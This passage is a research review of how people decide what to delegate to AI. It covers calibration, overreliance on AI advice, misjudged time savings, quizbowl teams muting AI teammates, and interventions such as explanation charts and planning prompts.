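The experiment also suggests that people project less onto AI than onto each other. Among participants who got no feedback, those who thought they had done badly on a set of questions expected a human partner to have done badly too, but they hardly lowered their estimates for an AI partner. This fits the weaker effect of difficulty that Dreyfuss and Raux found for ChatGPT.

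In Biswas and colleagues' simulation, people also carried some of their belief about the AI from one task to another, though the tasks were less alike than four trivia topics. Once the researchers accounted for people's belief about the AI at the end of a task, its actual accuracy on that task did not help predict what people expected of it on the next.

People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation started each task with estimates about 8 points higher, before seeing the AI do anything. Those who knew more about AI also started with higher estimates. People's first decisions about what to delegate to a new system may therefore depend more on their attitude to machines than on the system.

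### Does AI find the same things hard?

Projection does little harm if people and AI find the same things hard. Dreyfuss and Raux found almost no link between what people find hard and what AI finds hard, but they tested one model on one kind of question. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, answering questions on geography and science, and transforming text, with 15 wordings for each. The researchers rated every item by the percentage of people they expected to fail it.

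The harder an item was for people, the less often the models got it right. The link was strong on every task except addition in the BLOOM models, so people who expect more mistakes on hard items are usually right about these models. The range of items probably explains much of the difference from Dreyfuss and Raux's result. The sums in Zhou and colleagues' test ran from 1 to 100 digits, and longer sums give both people and language models more chances to make a mistake.

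Users couldn't find a level of difficulty at which these models were safe to rely on. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones, and was nearly perfect only on easy science questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest items of any task. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fail when a user types "Add 3913 and 92". People in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment who gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of success were mistaken about how reliable it is on easy questions.

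Early models often avoided hard questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. People who checked those answers frequently missed the errors. People are most tempted to delegate hard questions, which are also the ones where they are least able to notice that the AI has failed.

Newer models' errors match human difficulty less consistently. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that questions that are hard for students are often trivial for models, and that larger models didn't match human difficulty any better than smaller ones. The models agreed with each other about what was hard more than they agreed with people. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared models' mistakes on ten years of South Korean university entrance mathematics exams with the error rates of all the students who took them. How well the two matched depended on the model family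 and on how much computation a model could use for its answers. Changing the amount of computation changed which questions a model got right, not only how many. A user's sense of what a model finds hard could therefore become outdated when someone changes that setting.

On some tasks, how difficult people find a question doesn't predict how well AI will handle it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many experiments in which AI graded pupils' short answers, found that agreement among human graders on a question didn't predict the AI's agreement with them. Graders disagree when a question or its marking guide is ambiguous, while the analysis attributes the AI's failures to other causes, such as children's unusual spelling. Disagreement between graders is only one kind of difficulty, but a teacher might well use it to decide which questions to mark by hand.

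*The Shared Word* (2026) sorted Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Human difficulty was a useful guide to the mistakes of Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, which solved 18% of the puzzles with no correct human judgments and 47% of those with three. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct human judgments. Someone who assumed that the AI would fail on those puzzles too would see no reason to delegate them, even though they had the most to gain from doing so.

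## How access to AI changes people's sense of what they know

The experiments so far took people's knowledge of their own abilities as given and tested how well they used it. But often working with AI may change how people judge their abilities. If a quick answer is always available, they may stop noticing when they don't know something, or start counting the AI's knowledge as their own.

People deciding whether to delegate need to judge how likely they are to succeed alone. Most experiments on how AI access affects this judgment instead measure how confident people are in answers they gave with the AI's help. That confidence can be too high because people misjudge the AI, even if they still know what they could do alone.

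### Six questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty, and some could also ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, before answering.

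The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. If it were usually right, taking its answer instead of writing "I don't know" would be sensible, and the researchers could learn little about people's judgement from a drop in "I don't know" answers. In experiment 1a, the model answered live and failed to respond to about one request in ten. In the other experiments, participants saw one of three answers saved from that run. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

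| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved answers | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
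| 4: advice shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Press reports such as Constantin's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) said that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% when people had AI. Those figures are correct, but they come from experiment 1b, which had the largest drop. When no money was at stake, "I don't know" made up 17% to 44% of answers without AI and 1% to 6% with it. The count includes blanks and random typing, so some of it reflects people who didn't want to make an effort, and copying the AI's answer was just as easy for them.

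Without stakes, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People lost about two thirds of the right answers they could give alone, though they would have kept them all if they had used the AI only where they would otherwise have declined to answer. Their scores look like those of people who copied, since copying everything would have scored between 6% and 11%. One of the three saved answers about a turtle's colour was acceptable and one about the uniform was partly right, so the exact score depends on how the researchers marked the uniform answer.

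Only experiment 2 measured confidence. With no AI and no money at stake, people's confidence averaged 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they got 28% right. If we read the scale as a percentage chance, they were almost perfectly calibrated on average. With AI, their confidence averaged 76 and they got 10% right.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In experiment 3, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined, but none of the three experiments showed this. The money also didn't make up for the AI's bad advice. Under the payment rule, the average participant in experiment 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

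### What the film questions leave open

Judging by the results, the participants relied on the AI far too much, but this is less clear given what they could have expected. They didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and they never learned which answers were right. Someone used to getting good answers from AI has some reason to accept one about a film. In experiment 3, a person who copied the AI's answer every time would have earned more than the average person without AI if the AI had been right on just 47% of the questions.

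Stronger models would probably have met that standard. In July 2026, the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but their answers to the other five were mostly acceptable. A participant who copied from any of them would have outscored the typical person working alone.

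The experiments show what happens when people rely on an AI that is wrong, but not how often people do so in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. It probably does, since the participants couldn't tell that the advice they got was bad, but advice that is usually right would mostly improve people's answers.

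The experiments also don't show that the participants lost track of what they knew. Nobody asked them what they would have answered alone, and a rating of 76 may reflect trust in the AI. People who are only 30% sure of their own answer and see a fluent answer from an AI have good reason to switch if they think the AI is usually right. The participants' mistake was to think it was right about this kind of question, the error that Vafa and colleagues studied.

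### Law school questions with a chatbot

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to estimate their scores after working with AI. A journal later published the paper under its better-known title, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*. In the first of two studies, 246 people answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. They had to send ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, at least one message about each question before answering it.

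With AI, participants got 13.0 questions right on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who took the same test without AI in an earlier study by other researchers. The AI alone averaged 13.7. Participants thought they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of about 3.5 questions, which the researchers round to four.

Participants who gave themselves higher ratings for technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was weak, at about 0.2 in both studies, and these people didn't score any better. The researchers call this a paradox, since one might expect AI literacy to improve self-assessment. But they measured literacy by asking people to rate themselves, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test score.

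Unlike the first study, the second had its own group without AI. The researchers promised the study's 452 participants a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Without AI (207 people) | With AI (245 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated number right | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.61 | 0.62 |

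People overestimated their scores on this test with or without AI, and those with AI did so no more than those without it. The two groups were also about equally able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The headline of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes further than the evidence.

The AI may still have done some harm. It in effect made the test easier, and people are usually less overconfident on easier questions. If overconfidence had fallen as fast as in Juslin and colleagues' raw data, the 18-point rise in accuracy would have shrunk the overestimate by about two questions. It shrank by only about 0.1. The comparison is loose, because Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their data to the way researchers measure overconfidence.

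Without AI, people who scored low overestimated their scores the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. When people used AI, the researchers' statistical model showed almost no sign that weaker performers judged themselves less accurately, though the lowest scorers still overestimated by more in a simple comparison. Most people using AI scored close to 14, the AI's own score, so differences in skill showed less in their scores.

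The first study also measured the beliefs that matter most for delegation, though the researchers gave the results little emphasis. Before the test, participants expected to get 11.6 questions right without AI, about two more than people actually get. After 20 questions with AI, their estimate was still 11.6. They put the AI's own score at about 17 beforehand and 18 afterwards, around four more than it got (a few impossible answers above 20 inflate both estimates slightly). So they probably overestimated their joint score more because they overrated the AI than because their view of themselves had changed.

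Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, repeated the task with newer models and 559 people. The AI got five of the ten questions right. People overestimated their scores whether they saw the AI's answer alone, with a summary of its reasoning or with the full reasoning. No group worked without AI, so this experiment can't show whether the AI caused the overestimate. The group that saw the full reasoning had the largest overestimate and the lowest scores, but it also used a different model.

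### Judging oneself afterwards

*Designing Against Deskilling* gives more direct evidence against the idea that AI weakens self-assessment. In its experiment, which had 704 participants in five groups, people who had used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated their final test scores by 0.5 questions, compared with 0.9 for those who had worked without AI. Their discrimination was 0.70, compared with 0.75. Neither measure differed significantly across the five groups, but these two groups had about 80 people each with usable data, too few to rule out a drop in discrimination of 0.1.

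AI can also improve self-assessment, as von Zahn and colleagues found when estate agents and finance professionals saw how an AI's reasoning differed from their own. But *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. That would directly make people worse at judging when to delegate, because their self-confidence would partly reflect how sure the AI sounded.

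Koch argues that AI improves what people produce faster than it improves their understanding, and that people judge themselves by what they produce. He relies heavily on the law school experiments and says the gap between actual and estimated scores widened with AI. But the gap did not widen in the second study, which has the better comparison group. Koch allows that calibration may fail to improve rather than get worse, which fits the data better, and he notes that the direct evidence covers few kinds of task.

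### Misjudging time

People also delegate to save time, and they can misjudge the time saved even when they judge accuracy correctly. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied this with 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Another did them, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window on the same page.

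People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, and it saved 7.5. They predicted their time without AI well, estimating 99 seconds and taking 94. With AI, they estimated 43 seconds and took 86. On the easier version of each task, AI made people 10 seconds slower. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, so a faster model would not have helped much.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, report the same pattern from 1,237 people. Participants expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task. It saved no detectable time overall, although it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. The same team ran both studies with very similar tasks, so the second adds little independent confirmation.

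A wrong time estimate leads people to delegate the wrong items. Suppose a right answer is worth *v* and a second of the person's time is worth *c*. If the person and the AI have chances *h* and *a* of being right, and the item takes *t*ₕ seconds alone and *t*ₐ seconds with the AI (including writing the prompt and reading the answer), delegating pays when

*v*(*a* − *h*) + *c*(*t*ₕ − *t*ₐ) > 0.

When a person and the AI would both answer correctly, only time matters in choosing between them. Someone who thinks the AI takes 43 seconds when it takes 86 will hand over every item that would take them between 43 and 86 seconds alone, and lose time on each. These are mostly easy items, which people also tend to get right.

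The error can also reduce accuracy. People overestimated the time saved by about 48 seconds, which is worth 20 cents to someone whose time is worth $15 an hour. If a right answer is worth $2, that person will delegate items they are up to 10 percentage points more likely than the AI to get right, believing that the time saved makes up for the lost accuracy.

Someone may reasonably delegate to AI to avoid thinking, even if it takes a few seconds longer. In both studies, people assigned to use AI reported less mental effort than those who worked alone. But when people could choose, those who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. This second comparison is weaker because people who choose AI may differ from people who don't.

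Trying the AI didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment from *The efficiency-gain illusion*, some of the 592 participants had to do two tasks with AI, while others did two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks, choosing whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and they were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Habit may explain some of this, since the choice came straight after the first two tasks, but the people who had started with AI had also just seen how long it took.

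## Expert trivia teams that could silence their AI teammates

Most people in the experiments so far did an unfamiliar task once, for a small payment. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who practise their task as a hobby. In June 2025 the researchers held two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia game, one in person and one online. The 23 players averaged 3.2 years of competitive experience. They formed nine teams and played 24 matches with 16 AI agents as teammates. On the whole, these teams delegated fairly well.

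### How a match works

Each team has up to three people and two AIs. A match has 20 rounds. Each round opens with a tossup, a question that a moderator reads aloud, starting with obscure clues and ending with easy ones. Any player, human or AI, can interrupt and answer. A right answer earns 10 points, while interrupting with a wrong answer loses 5 and shuts the whole team out of that question. A team that answers a tossup correctly gets a bonus question with three parts worth 10 points each.

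On tossups, nobody checks an AI's answer before it counts as the team's. People's only control is to mute an AI before the match or between rounds, and it then stays silent until the match ends. One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it.

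This setup combines the two directions of delegation. The AI picks the questions it will answer, as in AI-to-human delegation, but people decide whether to let it. They never have to decide which individual questions to delegate, which people did badly in the Cologne experiments.

On bonuses, the AIs only give advice. The people agree on a first answer, see both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then choose a final answer. Muted AIs still give advice on bonuses, so a team can use an AI's answers without trusting it to interrupt at the right time.

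Entrants in an open competition built the AIs from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AIs' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%. Players knew them only by nicknames such as Magicarp, and each team chose two before a game. Teams learned which AIs were good, since the order in which they picked them roughly matched the points the AIs earned. With eight AIs in each tournament, the rank correlation was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, and only the in-person correlation was statistically significant.

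### Deciding when to mute

The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams earned more tossup points per match by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout. Those teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, which means knowing every question and AI answer in advance and muting each AI at the best moment. The ninth, a strong team, muted too much and lost points that its AIs would have won. Teams muted less when an AI had recently been right, and up to 30% more on themes such as music and spatial reasoning, where the AIs were weaker.

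The 79% was measured against an easier standard than the Cologne result, where people who could delegate got only about 13% of the way from their score alone to the best possible division. The perfect-foresight policy requires choosing only one moment to mute each AI per match, while the best possible division requires deciding who handles every image. The researchers also measured the gain against never muting. They don't report how a team would have done by muting both AIs from the start, which takes no judgement, even though the muting rate reached 100% on some themes.

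The estimate also leaves out bonuses. Teams averaged about 24.5 of the 30 points on a bonus, so an AI that wins a tossup earns its team much more than 10 points, and one that shuts its team out of a tossup loses the team much more than 5. Counting bonuses could make muting look better or worse.

The number of mutes is also unclear. The abstract reports 387 delegation decisions, but 387 is the number of tossup responses in the dataset, which lists about 150 mutes. Even 150 seems too high, because 24 matches with four AIs each allow at most 96 mutes if a mute lasts until the end of the match.

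Only 9% of the mutes came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early, the early ones by 9.8 questions on average. Gor and colleagues also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, and they suggest that teams gave up on AIs prematurely. These figures can't all be right. The early mutes could make the overall average at most 0.18 × 9.8, or about 1.8, questions early, and the late mutes shift it the other way.

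The figures are consistent if the average mute came 3.4 questions too *late*. The late mutes would then have come about 7 questions late on average, which agrees with the paper's remark that late mutes were more common than early ones but off by fewer questions. If so, teams usually left a poor AI active for too long.

A team had to see an AI make mistakes to learn that it was weak on the day's theme, whereas a policy with perfect foresight silences the AI before its first damaging mistake. Even a team that reacted sensibly to everything it saw would therefore nearly always silence the AI too late by Fok's standard, which grades decisions by their outcomes.

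### Knowing when they knew

People's interruptions were wrong 20.0% of the time and the AIs' 29.4%. Gor and colleagues say this shows people were better calibrated, but the error rate also depends on how much a player knows and how long the player waits, since the clues get easier. Greater knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, because people's first answers on the bonuses were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random from the team's two. More likely, people were better at recognizing when they knew the answer.

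The bonuses support this. One author watched recordings of the matches and noted whether each team seemed confident in its first answer. Teams were confident in 95% of their right first answers, but in only 18% of their wrong ones when an AI had the right answer. Their discrimination was about 0.89, well above the 0.61 of the people who took the law school test without AI. The comparison is rough, since the author may have known which answers were right. Teams with no answer also seem to have counted as unsure, and it is easier to notice that no answer comes to mind than to doubt an option on a multiple-choice test.

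### Taking advice

The teams' final bonus answers were right 81.7% of the time, which was better than their people alone or either of their AIs alone. A team that always picked the right AI whenever either of its two was right would have scored 77.6%. The people or an AI had the right answer to begin with in 81.2% of cases, slightly below the teams' final score. Teams sometimes worked out an answer that nobody had at first, but that added only about one point. Software marked the AIs' answers and may have rejected some that were right.

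In the table, the errors on wrong first answers are underreliance, and those on right first answers are overreliance.

| Situation | Cases | Share with the error |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong first answer, right one available from an AI** | 998 | 3.9% |
| Team unsure | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| One AI gave the same wrong answer | 31 | 64.5% |
| **Right first answer** | 666 | 1.7% |
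| Neither AI gave the same answer | 62 | 12.9% |

(The two groups add up to more than the 1,440 bonus answers that the paper reports, so the counts are approximate.)

The overall rates are low mainly because most of these decisions were easy. Teams were unsure in 820 of the 998 cases of the first kind, and people with no answer of their own lose nothing by taking someone else's. Teams that were confident and wrong missed the AI's right answer about one time in six. The 3.9% also leaves out teams that gave up their own answer but picked the wrong AI. At least one AI agreed with most of the right first answers, so teams had little reason to drop them. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up a right answer about one time in eight.

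*2025 Competition Results*, from QANTA, the University of Maryland quizbowl project behind the tournaments, gives an example from a question about capitals. Some teams had discussed the right answer, Luxembourg City, but moved towards the AIs' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels. Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* reports that the researchers were surprised that skilled players often trusted their own knowledge over an AI's conflicting answer, and were frequently right to.

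The 64.5% is 20 of 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But when exactly one AI agrees with the team, the team's answer is usually right. In their July 2026 version, where the rate is 60.7%, the team and exactly one AI agreed on a right answer 184 times, and only 25 times on a wrong answer that the other AI could have corrected. A team that always switched in this situation would have lost 184 right answers and gained at most 25.

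In the paper's breakdown, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time when the two AIs gave different answers. The paper wrongly attributes this rate to cases in which both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. That happened only seven times when the team was right, and the team kept its answer every time.

The AIs' confidence scores did little to help teams choose between conflicting answers. When teams relied on the scores, they were right about half the time, which is near chance. This is based on only about 11 choices, and teams may have used the scores only when they had no better evidence. Scores from different AIs were also hard to compare. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When teams instead judged the answers by their own knowledge of the subject, they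 were right more than 90% of the time.

### What could explain the better result

Muting an AI takes less judgement than sorting images. A team only has to know whether the AI is helping on the current theme, since the AI's confidence determines which questions it answers. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2021 Cologne experiment failed to act on an equally simple judgement, that the AI was better overall.

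The studies also had opposite defaults. Participants in Cologne kept the image unless they acted, and they delegated too little, whereas quizbowl teams' AIs stayed active unless muted, and teams muted them too late. Inertia would produce both results, but it does less harm in quizbowl because an interruption gains points on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and the AIs' interruptions were right 71% of the time.

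Players also found out immediately whether an AI had been right, and a bad interruption visibly hurt the team. Feedback on every image changed nothing in Cologne, but a wrong answer there only meant missing out on 5 cents. The quizbowl prizes were also small, at $50 to $150 per team, so any effect of the stakes probably came from wanting to win.

Muting was worthwhile because the questions targeted known weaknesses of AI. The sign-up page, *2025 human teams* (2025), stated this and promised to reward "the ability to see through computer BS", so players arrived suspicious of the AIs, with some reason. A team inclined to mute would lose points with an AI that is rarely wrong. The models in these tournaments have long been superseded, so the same teams might gain nothing by muting a current one.

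Expertise may have helped people recognize what they knew, but it didn't reliably help them use the AIs. Strong teams, including the one that lost points by muting, sometimes ignored good advice. Weak teams followed bad advice, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. All the players had some experience, so the study can't show how novices would have done.

The study can't separate these explanations, because every team had immediate feedback, a reason to win, fallible AIs and a mute button. Players could also talk to each other during bonuses, which people in most of the laboratory studies could not. Nine teams are too few to isolate any of these influences by comparing teams. Some players had also worked on the study, as one of the paper's authors and two of its question writers appear among the prize winners.

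The rules for QANTA's 2026 tournament come closer to testing delegation of single questions. Under QANTA's *Human Rules*, a team can choose to control when an AI interrupts. The players may see the AI's confidence while the moderator reads, and they decide whether to submit its answer without knowing what the answer is. QANTA's *Human Teams* explains that the format also includes people playing alone and AIs playing alone, which gives a baseline that the 2025 matches lacked.

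Teams now also earn fewer points for a correct bonus answer if they have looked at the AIs' answers, 5 instead of 10. At the 2025 teams' accuracy, a team would earn about 4.3 points per bonus part if it never looked and about 4.1 if it always did. A team that looked only when it was unsure would earn about 5.9, if the AI answers it took were right as often as in 2025.

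## Attempts to improve human delegation

Quizbowl players only had to notice whether an AI was helping their team, and they saw the result after every question. Delegating item by item without learning the results is harder. Researchers have tried to make it easier by giving people information, training them and changing the AI. Two studies discussed earlier found modest gains. Accuracy rose slightly when Fügener and colleagues enforced a delegation rule, and fewer of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants delegated everything to the AI when it seemed less human.

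Handing more items to a stronger AI raises accuracy even when people pick the items at random, so the number of items they handed over matters as well as the number that came out right.

### Information about the task and the AI

In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to use a person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People in a trial run got only 57% right.

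Each participant saw 12 cases. For each one, they rated how well they and the AI were suited to it and decided whether to delegate. Afterwards they answered all 12 themselves, including the ones they had delegated. They earned 5 pence whenever the party they had chosen got a case right, and another 5 pence for each case they answered correctly themselves.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first got no extra information. The second could open bar charts about incomes, showing, for instance, the share of people at each education level who earned more than $50,000. The third could open charts of how often the AI was right at each level, and the fourth could open both kinds.

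| Information | Accuracy of person and AI together, compared with no information | Cases delegated out of 12, compared with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Charts of incomes | +1.7 points | −0.85 |
| Charts of the AI's accuracy | +2.5 points | +0.97 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 |

Only the 7.2-point gain was statistically significant, and none of the three groups delegated significantly more or less than the first. One sign in the paper's table of delegation counts is reversed, so the figures here are based on the other entries.

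Extra delegation can explain only a small part of that gain. Even if the AI had always been right, handing it another 0.68 cases at random would have added about 0.3 right answers out of 12, or 2.4 points. The other 5 points must have come from choosing more suitable cases to delegate or from better answers on the cases people kept. Spitzer and colleagues mention both explanations. The income charts could have helped with either, since they show how income varies with education and working hours.

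The income charts alone made people feel better suited to the task, and they delegated less. The paper treats this added self-confidence as a benefit, but its figures show that accuracy fell. It reports the effect on accuracy as 0.06, with an interval from −0.09 to −0.02, so the 0.06 must be missing a minus sign. People who felt more capable probably kept cases that the AI would have got right.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need both kinds of chart because delegating means comparing themselves with the AI. The income charts help people judge their own chances of success, and the accuracy charts help them judge the AI's. Participants did make this comparison. The odds of delegating more than doubled when someone rated the AI ten points more suitable for a case, and fell by more than half when they rated themselves ten points more suitable.

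Even with both kinds of chart, people and AI together didn't outperform the AI alone. The charts of the AI's accuracy also increased mental effort. The method needs items that fall into countable groups, such as levels of education, so it would be difficult to use for photographs or emails.

### Teaching people about AI

In *AI Knowledge*, Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023) taught people about AI in general, including its strengths and weaknesses compared with humans, instead of giving them figures about a particular system. They then had them delegate images. According to Pinski's (2024) summary in *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, the training improved people's delegation decisions, which raised their performance.

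Spitzer and colleagues report that the training led people to follow more closely their own judgement of whether they or the AI was better suited to an image. They say in one place that performance improved and in another that the training had no effect on it. Some of the Cologne participants did not follow their own judgement when they kept images they had rated as uncertain. Training of this kind can therefore help people make better choices about which items to delegate, but only to the extent that they judge the items correctly.

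### Correcting people's view of themselves

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tried to improve people's judgement of when to rely on AI. They gave 249 people multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, with advice from an AI. People who overestimated their own scores relied on the AI too little. Some participants then got a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes.

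The tutorial made people's estimates of their own scores much more accurate, but the overall gains in performance and in appropriate reliance on the AI were not statistically significant. People who had overestimated themselves used the AI more appropriately afterwards, but those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse in both reliance and scores.

He et al. suspect that the tutorial made the second group feel superior to the AI. Even without that feeling, correcting people's view of themselves can do harm if their error was offsetting another one. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 70% of the time, but the person believes these figures are 50% and 55%. They follow the AI throughout and score 70%. After a tutorial that corrects only their view of themselves, they rely on their own answers and score 60%.

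Chance could also account for part of both changes. Someone who happens to do unusually well in the first round is more likely to look like an underestimator and will probably do worse in the next round with or without a tutorial. The reverse holds for people who look like overestimators.

The tutorial addressed calibration by telling people how good they were overall. This could change how much they used the AI, but it helped them less in recognizing which of their answers were wrong. The study also tested advice rather than delegation, since participants could read the AI's answer before deciding.

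### Showing professionals how the AI reasons

In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, estate agents each priced four apartments and decided beforehand which ones to leave to the AI. One group first saw charts of how features such as floor space and year of construction affected the AI's prices. The researchers didn't tell either group how accurate the AI was.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
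| Agents' estimate of their own accuracy | 54% | 44% |
| Actual accuracy (within 10% of the listed price) | 11% | 14% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments the agents kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error on apartments they delegated | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The agents became less overconfident, though they still thought they were three times as accurate as they were. They delegated more, and their errors fell by far more than the extra delegation explains. If the group without an explanation had delegated another 13% of the apartments at random, the error on those would have dropped from the agents' €478,000 to the AI's roughly €100,000, cutting the overall error by about €49,000. The overall error actually fell by €151,000, which suggests that the agents also made better choices about which apartments to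 delegate.

The explanation probably did not improve results just by teaching agents to price apartments better. For one of the four apartments, agents had to decide whether to delegate before seeing any details. When they priced that apartment themselves, those who had seen the explanation made errors just as large as those who hadn't. The explanation also increased trust in the AI, which accounted for about a third of the extra delegation but not for the better results.

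However, a few expensive apartments can dominate an average error measured in euros. Most of the extra delegation was for apartments in Munich and Berlin, which suggests that agents improved in a simpler way, by leaving whole cities to the AI. They could do this without knowing which apartments they would misprice.

The loan experiment gives a better view of item-by-item judgement, because the finance and insurance professionals rated their confidence on each loan. Of the 200 recruited, 152 passed the attention checks. Each saw 30 loans, half of which the borrowers had failed to repay, and could read the details of 25 before deciding whether to delegate. The researchers classed a loan as easy if at least 70% of people in an earlier test had predicted its outcome correctly, and as hard otherwise.

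| | Easy loans | Hard loans |
|---|---|---|
| Share people got right in the earlier test | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without explanation | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with explanation | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Without an explanation, people were only 2 points less confident on the hard loans than on the easy ones. The explanation widened this gap to 5 points, but the gap in accuracy was 34 points. Confidence on the hard loans was still 61%, although people did worse than chance on them.

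This small gain in discrimination had a small effect. Delegation rose from 53.5% to 59.1% of the loans and accuracy from 63.2% to 66%. The AI was right on at most 70% of the loans and people on about 57%, so delegating another 5.6% of the loans at random would have added at most 0.8 points. If the 2.8-point gain was real, most of it came from better choices. But it was only just statistically significant (p = .042), and the researchers had picked loans that people found very easy or very hard, which makes the two kinds easier to tell apart than they would be in a loan officer's ordinary work.

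People's confidence also fell on the easy loans, which they were good at. The researchers warn that explanations may make some experts too cautious, leading them to hand over work they do well.

### Planning before handing work over

When people delegate a report instead of a loan decision, they also have to tell the AI what they want. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to improve these instructions. In the experiment, 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used a version of the program that asked them to set out their goals and split the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. It then let them revise these plans in their own words. The others used the same program without these prompts.

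The group with the prompts wrote better briefs, with clearer recommendations and better organization. They kept some of this advantage on the second brief, which everyone wrote without the prompts, and they still gave the AI clearer goals and broke the work down more. There was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. Participants wrote both briefs in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long the habit of planning lasts.

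Everyone used the AI for both briefs, so the experiment didn't test whether people choose the right work to delegate. The prompts covered only planning, not checking the AI's draft. In the rule for delegating, *a* is the AI's chance of doing the job well. The prompts raised *a* but didn't give the person its value.

The people who did better with the prompts also found the AI less helpful and reported more mental effort. Given the choice, they might well turn the prompts off, or give the AI less work because using it felt harder. People who judge an AI by how easy it is to use can undervalue or overvalue it. Participants in Yu and colleagues' studies, for example, thought the AI saved them far more time than it did.

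### Building an AI for the people who use it

These remedies are all meant to change the person delegating. Greenwood and colleagues instead accept that people will see only part of what matters and ask which AI would serve them best. A simplified version of one of their examples, an assistant that books flights, shows why the most accurate AI can be a poor choice for delegation.

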